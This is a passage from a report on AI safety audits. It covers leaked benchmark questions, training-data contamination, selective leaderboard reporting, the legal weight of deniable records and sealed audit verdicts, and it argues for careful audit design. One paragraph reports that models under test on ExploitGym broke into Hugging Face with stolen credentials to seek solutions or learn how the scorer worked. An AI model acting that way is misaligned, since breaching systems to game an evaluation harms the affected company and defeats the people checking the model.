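None of these campaigns involved an audit, and an auditor's 1,000 answers would add little to a collection of millions. But the defences against copying could hinder an auditor. Someone who sends many similar questions about one dangerous subject looks much like a copier, and a developer may ban the account. If the auditor asks for an exemption, the developer learns which account is the auditor's and could give it a more cautious model.

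### Test questions that developers have seen

It is often hard to tell whether test data has leaked. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult math problems built by the research group Epoch AI. In December 2024, OpenAI announced a record score on it for its o3 model. In January 2025, Epoch was criticized because OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to a large part of the problems and solutions, and some of the mathematicians who wrote them hadn't known this. Epoch acknowledged that it should have been more open. It said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material, and that OpenAI would not see a separate set of problems held back for independent checks.

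Nobody showed that OpenAI had broken that agreement. OpenAI had access because it was the sponsor, not because of theft or a careless employee, but outsiders had only the two organisations' word that this access hadn't affected the score. An auditor whose client pays for the test could end up in the same position.

The questions in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test, have always been public. They are real problems from public software projects, so a developer that collects code from the web can pick them up by accident. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

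Chatbot Arena reveals its questions to developers in normal operation. Volunteers on the site type a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A developer that serves its model through its own API receives every prompt that volunteers send to that model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied about 2 million of these contests. They estimated that Google received 19.2% of all the site's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with public weights received 29.7% combined.

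Singh and colleagues also trained versions of a model on mixtures containing different amounts of Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but helped little on other tasks. So a developer could climb the Arena ranking without making its model much better in general.

The site also let some developers test models privately and publish only the result they liked best. Meta tested 27 private versions in the month before it released Llama 4. To see how much this could help, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, so chance could explain the gap. If that margin is a 95% interval, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points too high on average.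 Real versions also differ in quality, so the developer can choose from a wider range of scores.

Several of the study's authors work at Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena and so has a stake in the argument. The experiment with identical copies doesn't depend much on anyone's motives, though. Private testing is a different problem from leaked questions, since a developer could gain from it without seeing any of the prompts.

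In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while being tested on ExploitGym. They used stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws to get in. OpenAI first explained that the models had worked out that Hugging Face might hold the test's solutions and had gone looking for secret information that would help them cheat, but METR concluded in August that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. OODA Loop's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) quotes Hugging Face as saying that the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. OpenAI was running the test itself, with no outside auditor.

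### How much a leaked test inflates a score

Xu and colleagues (2024) carried out the survey of 31 models that Trask and colleagues cite as evidence of widespread leaks. They looked for benchmark questions that the models predicted suspiciously well. A survey of finished models can't easily measure how much the leaks raised the models' scores, because nobody has versions of those models trained without the leaked questions for comparison.

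In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained dozens of small language models from scratch, with 34 million to 344 million parameters. They put between zero and 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions, into the training text. The models trained with zero copies were the clean ones, used for comparison. Models trained with up to 10 copies scored about as badly as the clean ones. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to near the maximum.

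When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the models' accuracy fell back to almost zero, which showed that they hadn't learned mathematics. An auditor can use the same check. If the auditor in the running example reworded all 1,000 prompts and the 600 memorised refusals no longer worked, the expected number of harmful answers would rise from 12 to 30.

Refusals may not behave like mathematics solutions, however. A model trained to refuse one request may also refuse a reworded version of it, in which case it has become safer at least for that request. The study also checked models by making them choose their words more randomly. This cut scores by a factor of up to 40 in heavily contaminated models and about two in lightly contaminated ones, because one wrong word can stop a model from reproducing a long memorised solution. The check affected short solutions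 much less. A refusal is often a single sentence, so this check would probably work less well in a safety test.

It is hard to tell how many copies would matter in a commercial model. For the largest model in the study, 100 copies of MATH made up about 2% of the training text. A set of 1,000 prompts accidentally included in trillions of words would be a far smaller share, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that further training on fresh text weakened the effect. But larger models gained more from the same number of copies, and a developer might use leaked prompts late in training, with little fresh text afterwards. Schaeffer and colleagues warn that the thresholds could differ in larger models.

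Even a single copy of the test data in training made the test solutions more predictable to almost all the models than any amount of clean training would have, by the study's extrapolation. But it didn't noticeably raise their scores, so an auditor who looks only at scores could miss a small leak. To check predictability, an auditor needs the probabilities the model assigns to each word, which requires at least grey-box access.

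### Recalling a model and replacing a test

A developer can't retrieve leaked weights because it has no way to find every copy. Leaked models become less valuable as better ones appear, and few people would now make much effort to steal the original LLaMA. But the danger may not shrink at the same rate, since a model that can help someone make a weapon can still do so after its developer releases a better one.

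Answers collected for distillation can't be recalled either, but the developer can cut off the accounts to limit further copying. Improving the model also reduces the value of what the copiers already have, unless they can also access the new version, as MiniMax allegedly did.

An auditor can replace a leaked test. If an expert needed an hour to write and check each prompt, 1,000 new ones would take about six months of full-time work. A reserve of unused prompts, like the one MLCommons drew on for the Gemini pilot, makes replacement much faster, but somebody has to pay for it in advance.

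The new prompts may also be easier or harder than the old ones. If a model gives 30 harmful answers on the old test and its successor gives 12 on the new one, the auditor can't tell how much of the improvement is real. It could run both tests on a model that finished training before the leak and use the difference to adjust the scores. All this assumes the auditor finds out about the leak. Until then, it may keep reporting 1.2% for a model with a true rate of 3%, and the developer may already have released the model based on that figure.

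If leaked prompts or answers contain dangerous instructions, replacing the test data doesn't undo the harm, and neither does deniability. An auditor should therefore protect such material as carefully as a developer protects its weights, and perhaps delete the harmful answers after grading them.

### Leaks that enclaves or proofs could have prevented

An enclave can hide weights and test questions, but it can't help when the system gives its answers to the wrong person or the questions were public from the start.

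| Case | Could an enclave have prevented it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA and Miqu | Probably | Recipients could have used the models without holding a readable copy, though some research would have been harder |
| Prompts from Chatbot Arena | Yes, in principle | Developers would no longer have received the prompts |
| Fireworks, second break-in | Possibly | Someone who broke in through the cloud provider might have found only encrypted data |
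| FrontierMath | Only if the sponsor had agreed | OpenAI had access by arrangement |
| Choosing the best of several private scores | No | Developers could do this without seeing any prompts |
| Mythos | No | The group used the model through a working connection |
| Distillation | No | Copiers need only the answers |
| SWE-bench Verified | No | The problems came from public projects |
| Hugging Face | Probably not | The model being tested broke into another company's systems |

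Ordinary measures would have helped more than an enclave in several of these cases. Stricter control of contractors' accounts and less predictable web addresses might have kept the Discord group out of Mythos, and a test environment with no route to the internet might have contained OpenAI's agents. Singh and colleagues want the Arena to publish every score, including those of private versions, to prevent selective reporting. An enclave that recorded each test in a public log could make this rule easier to enforce.

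Zero-knowledge proofs would probably not have stopped any of these leaks. The people who received LLaMA and Miqu wanted to use the models, and a proof about a model's answers would not have let them do that. In the test-data cases, the developer would still have had to see the questions to make the proof. Singh and colleagues also found that the version of a model on the Arena's public ranking may not match the one customers can use, and a proof could have helped with that weakness.

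These cases can't show how often leaks happen, because each became known only after someone noticed it or talked about it. Whoever leaked LLaMA and Miqu put the files on public websites, but a spy agency that copied a model would keep quiet, and so would an auditor's employee who sold a test set to one developer. Affected companies may also find out late. Greig reports that Notion, a software company that used Fireworks, first heard about the October break-ins on 2 November and learned from Fireworks only on 6 November that the intruders might have accessed its customers' data. Leaked prompts are even harder to notice, because the developer's copy looks like any other training text and the auditor's copy isn't missing.

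## How courts, the public and regulators treat such evidence

If the auditor's unsigned record of 12 harmful answers leaks, the developer can truthfully say that nothing in the file proves where the answers came from. That defence works only if people accept it. Nobody seems to have tested it on audit records, but several studies of private messages suggest that judges and ordinary people usually believe the record anyway.

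### WhatsApp messages in court

WhatsApp uses the same core protocol as Signal, so its messages are deniable in the cryptographic sense. In *Cryptographic Deniability*, Yadav, Gosain and Seamons (2023) looked for US court decisions in which this deniability made a difference. With a law student's help, they searched the legal database Westlaw for decisions that had admitted or rejected WhatsApp chats as evidence, and found 228 cases. Two researchers and the student read the cases separately, then agreed on how much the chats had mattered.

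Chats served as evidence in 155 of the cases. In the other 73, WhatsApp came up for some other reason, such as notifying someone of a lawsuit. In 79 of the 155, the chats alone could have decided whether one side's case succeeded, and in the other 76 they only supported other evidence. No judge rejected the chats because somebody might have forged them. But no party made the cryptographic argument, so the study can't show how a court would respond to it.

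Some defendants argued more generally that the messages were unreliable. In *United States v. Ojimba*, the defendant pointed to the risk of hacking, but the court found no persuasive evidence for the objection and left reliability to the jury. In *United States v. Ozbirn*, analysts recovered messages from the sender's phone that were nearly identical to the recipients' screenshots.

In *Real-World Deniability in Messaging*, Collins, Colombo and Huguenin-Dumittan found much the same in Switzerland. They read 341 criminal decisions in French or Italian that mentioned WhatsApp. Chats served as evidence in 140. In two of these, a party denied writing the messages, and the judges accepted the messages both times. In one case, a woman said someone might have altered the messages or the sender's name. The court found this unconvincing and refused to have the phones analysed, partly because it thought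 even proof of forgery wouldn't change the outcome. In the other, a man claimed somebody had impersonated him from a new phone number, but the judges thought the content pointed to him and found the alleged plot far-fetched.

Both studies relied on written decisions, so they would miss settled disputes and doubtful chats that lawyers chose not to use.

### A screenshot and a denial

Reitinger, Malkin and colleagues, in *Is Cryptographic Deniability Sufficient?*, asked 1,200 people in the US to imagine they were jurors in a governor's bribery trial. The main evidence was a screenshot of a message in which he seemed to accept a bribe. The first round had 600 participants, 100 for each of six versions of the defence. In the simplest version, the defence just said the screenshot was fake. Of those who saw this version, 66% believed the governor had taken the bribe, 5% believed he hadn't, and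 29% thought both equally likely.

The other five versions added some evidence for the denial. The table shows how much each raised the odds that a juror would be more inclined to believe the governor.

| What the defence added | Odds compared with a bare denial |
|---|---|
| Two cryptographers' testimony, in technical language | 5.6 times |
| Similar testimony in plain language | 6.3 times |
| An app that lets users edit their chats, with an example of a fake | 8.5 times |
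| The same app, which jurors could try | 10.7 times |
| The same app, with fake messages that the governor's side had planted earlier | 7.0 times |

With any of these additions, the share of jurors who believed the accusation fell to between 13% and 29%. Most who stopped believing it were undecided rather than convinced of the defendant's innocence, but undecided jurors usually voted to acquit. According to Collins and colleagues, guilty verdicts fell from 71% to at most 26%.

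A second round, with 200 people in each of three groups, confirmed that trying the editing app was more persuasive than hearing experts explain the protocol in plain language. Just learning that the app existed was nearly as persuasive as trying it. The planted fakes made some jurors suspicious, and one wrote that the governor's staff "would never do that as a test". Auditors who use decoys to make a leaked file less believable may meet the same suspicion.

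About 70% of participants had faked a screenshot or thought they could. So people can know that forgery is easy and still trust a particular screenshot until someone gives them a reason to doubt it. The experiment probably exaggerates the difference, because a defendant who offers no evidence in court looks suspicious, and real jurors would hear much more about the case.

Yadav and colleagues found similar trust outside the courtroom. They interviewed 12 people about a friend who claims that another friend has insulted them. Nobody accepted the spoken claim unconditionally, but nine fully trusted it if the friend showed them the chat on a phone, even if that friend had a history of lying. In a separate survey of 664 people, only 0.6% correctly identified the meaning of one chat program's definition of deniability. Asked what they wanted from their own online communication, 60.2% chose only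 the assurance that senders can't later disown their messages, and 12.7% chose only deniability. Earlier questions about proving who had sent a message may have influenced those answers.

### Has deniability failed?

Yadav and colleagues conclude that deniability is ineffective in practice, and so do Collins and colleagues, who also argue that the usual definition is too narrow because it covers only the cryptographic messages. In their model, a judge also gets the recipient's phone, some of the server's data and any other context. A system is deniable only if somebody could realistically produce a fake phone state that the judge couldn't tell from a real one. Signal fails this test because its server normally checks who is sending each message, and an option that hides the sender from the server puts a sender-specific certificate inside the message. Collins and colleagues want Signal to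 let users edit any message stored on their own phones, which fits the finding that jurors respond to an easy forgery tool.

Leiken and Park (2026), in *On the Credibility of Deniable Communication in Court*, disagree that courts are making a mistake. Courts have always had to deal with evidence that might be false, because witnesses can lie and people can fake letters. Under US federal rules, the side that presents a record needs only enough support for a reasonable jury to find that the record is what that side claims. Usually a witness testifies to this, for example by saying "that is my conversation with the defendant". A witness who lies risks prosecution, the other side can cross-examine, and the jury decides how much weight to give the record. A record is relevant if it makes an important fact even slightly more or less likely.

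On this view, deniability is working as intended, because without a signature, the side that relies on a message has to find a witness or other supporting evidence, which its opponent can challenge. Leiken and Park suggest judging a record's credibility by how long the system keeps messages by default, how easily someone could forge one, and how good a forgery would have to be to fool the people in question. A crude fake might fool friends but fail once a court brings in forensic experts.

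The two sides partly disagree about what deniability is for. It has not made courts ignore records, but it does stop a record from proving its own origin, and a developer can't realistically expect more. Neither side has good evidence on how often courts catch forgeries. Leiken and Park know of no case in which anyone showed that a party had forged a transcript from a secure messaging app, which could mean that such forgeries are rare or that they go undetected.

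### From chats to audit records

An audit record is probably harder to deny in court than a private message. A private message may have only one witness, who may hold a grudge, whereas an audit involves staff on both sides and leaves a contract, invoices and server logs. If the developer still has the model, a court could also order the developer to run the 12 prompts again. If the model gave similar answers, the missing signature would hardly matter.

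Forgery by the auditor is also harder to expose when only the auditor has the transcript, as in a double-blind test or one where the developer agrees to store nothing. Leiken and Park expect the other party to notice a forged chat because it has its own copy, but they acknowledge that this doesn't apply to business records that only one side holds. Leaving the developer without a copy protects the prompts, but the developer then can't show that someone later changed an answer. The auditor could fix this by giving the developer a commitment to the transcript as soon as the test ends.

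Deleting the record can count against whoever deleted it. Leiken and Park cite a case in which a US court penalised a company for deleting files after a lawsuit had started. Nobody could recover the files, but leftover data proved that the company had deleted them. In one of the Swiss cases, judges treated the disappearance of messages from a man's phone as a further sign of guilt. If the parties want to delete the 12 harmful answers after grading, they should agree on a schedule before any dispute arises, and stop deleting if one does.

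Email can also undermine a deniable protocol, because many mail servers automatically sign outgoing messages to combat spam. In 2016, about 58,000 emails leaked from Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, and as Reitinger and colleagues describe, the campaign claimed that someone had doctored them. Security researchers then used the servers' signatures to show that the messages were unaltered, even though the senders hadn't signed anything themselves. An AI developer could likewise use a deniable proof for the 12 answers and then quote them to the auditor in an email that its own server signs.

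The survey results are less certain to apply to the journalists, customers and competitors who would read a leaked audit record, because they are not much like mock jurors. If they do react similarly, a developer that only calls the record fake will persuade few of them. The developer would persuade more by demonstrating a program that uses an auditor's key to make a valid-looking record with any number of failures. But the demonstration would also remind everyone that the auditor could have invented its favourable reports.

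### Why outsiders want proof they can check

The argument that courts cope well with deniable records depends on powers that most outsiders don't have. A court can call the auditor as a witness, order the developer to hand over logs and punish anyone who lies. A hospital choosing between two models can't do any of this, and neither can a foreign government deciding whether to allow one. They have to rely on an auditor whom the developer chose and may have paid. If the auditor is wrong about the 2% ceiling, people who had no say in the audit may be harmed.

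Publicly checkable proof would also make it harder for the developer and the auditor to mislead everyone else. If both want a quick release, they have little reason to expose each other's mistakes, and critics can't check the audit using a record that either of them could have forged. Two governments that distrust each other have an even stronger reason to want such proof, because neither is likely to accept an auditor that answers to the other.

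*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) states that the public and policymakers still know little about how companies evaluate their most advanced models. Companies' access policies vary widely, and some give outsiders almost no access to unreleased models.

### Why developers and auditors want private records

The same report, from the British defence think tank RUSI, also makes the case for secrecy. It draws on three workshops in late 2025 and individual consultations with 39 experts in all, including evaluators, security specialists and staff of AI companies. Google supported the project. The group identified seven kinds of risk from giving outsiders access:

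- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- tampering with the model
- ways around its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- stolen login details
- access that remains open after the work ends

Hurel and colleagues then matched these risks to the kinds of data an evaluator might see. The auditor in the running example would record only the model's final answers and its pattern of refusals, but even these could help someone get around the safeguards, train an imitation or reconstruct some of the model's capabilities. They say some threats are hypothetical and public evidence on others is limited, so their report is a better argument for caution than for any particular level of secrecy.

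Secrecy may also lead to better audits. A company that expects a rival or a plaintiff to use every recorded failure against it has a reason to commission narrower tests, or to ask for the worst findings by telephone to keep them out of the written record. The public would then be able to verify the record, but the test would have avoided the difficult questions. An auditor that has to publish its prompts after each test also has to keep paying for new ones, which could lead to smaller or weaker tests.

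The dispute is easier to settle for some parts of the record than others. Outsiders have a strong claim to see the verdict and to have some assurance that the auditor reached it honestly. They rarely need the text of the 12 harmful answers, but they have more reason to want the prompts, because they can't judge whether the test was hard enough without them.

### What the law protects

European law encourages both access and confidentiality. Hurel and colleagues explain that the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate dangerous capabilities and carry out adversarial testing. Developers that sign the accompanying code of practice promise independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources". Neither the code nor any common standard specifies how much access is sufficient.

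Article 78 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires public authorities, certification bodies and others involved in applying the law to protect the trade secrets and source code they obtain. This limits what they may pass on, but it doesn't make a leaked file any weaker as evidence. The article may not cover an auditor that a developer hires privately, so their contract should set out duties of confidentiality.

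California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and, for new models, reports that include the extent to which they used outside evaluators. Developers may redact trade secrets and details that could endanger security or public safety. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. This preserves evidence for a later investigation, but the only required copy stays with the developer, which has the most to lose. The law also doesn't require an outside audit.

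### A public verdict with sealed evidence

The auditor could publish a result such as "12 of 1,000" and keep the transcripts sealed. For the result to be useful, the auditor should also say how thoroughly it tested the model. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for this purpose, ranging from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous verification meant to withstand deception. A buyer could then tell a brief check from a long investigation, though the level does not measure how safe the model is.

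An auditor can use the Canadian AI Safety Institute's exceptions to openness to help decide what to leave out. In the running example, the auditor could publish its general method and the number of prompts on each subject, but withhold all the prompts about weapons and cyberattacks and any others that drew harmful answers. It would also need to keep some details of the grading rules private.

A verdict of this kind depends on the auditor's honesty, but the auditor can make it possible for a court to check the evidence later:

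1. It adds a fresh random number to each of the 1,000 entries, which contain a prompt, an answer and a grade, and hashes each entry.
2. It combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this until only one value remains, which takes ten rounds.
3. It publishes that value with the score, and an independent custodian stores the entries and random numbers.
4. If a court orders the custodian to open an entry, the custodian reveals the entry, its random number and up to ten other hashes. An expert uses them to recompute the published value.

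A match shows that nobody has changed that entry since the auditor published the value. The other 999 entries stay hidden, so the court can examine one disputed answer and the rest of the test is still usable. The parties could also prove in zero knowledge that exactly 12 of the sealed entries are graded "harmful", which requires far less computation than proving what the model did. Collins and colleagues mention a similar idea that Frankle and colleagues had in 2018 for letting the public audit warrants that intelligence courts issue in secret.

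The match doesn't show that the model wrote the answer, because the auditor could have invented the answer before publishing the value. An enclave could reduce this risk by running the test and computing the value itself, but the developer could then no longer plausibly deny any entry the custodian opens. A developer would have little reason to agree to the opening of a damaging entry, so the parties need to settle in advance who can order the custodian to open one and on what grounds. Publishing the value also reveals that an audit took place.

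### Several auditors

Using several auditors makes the verdict less dependent on any one of them. If three auditors act independently and each has a 5% chance of inventing a failure, the chance that at least two do so is about 0.7%. Auditors who depend on the same client for work, or use the same prompts, are not fully independent, so the protection is weaker.

The parties also have to decide how to combine the auditors' results. Suppose the model's true rate of harmful answers is 1.2%, well below the promised ceiling of 2%, and each of three auditors uses 1,000 fresh prompts and allows at most 12 harmful answers. The model has about a 58% chance of passing each test, but only about a 19% chance of passing all three. If the auditors instead pool their results and allow at most 46 harmful answers in 3,000, its chance of passing is about 96%. A model exactly at the ceiling still has only about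 a 4% chance of passing, the same as in a single test.

Pooling requires the auditors to agree on what counts as harmful and to know each other's grading rules. It also means paying for three sets of prompts and protecting three sets of transcripts. The developer has to give three organisations access and close each one's access when it finishes, since access left open is one of the seven risks Hurel and colleagues list.
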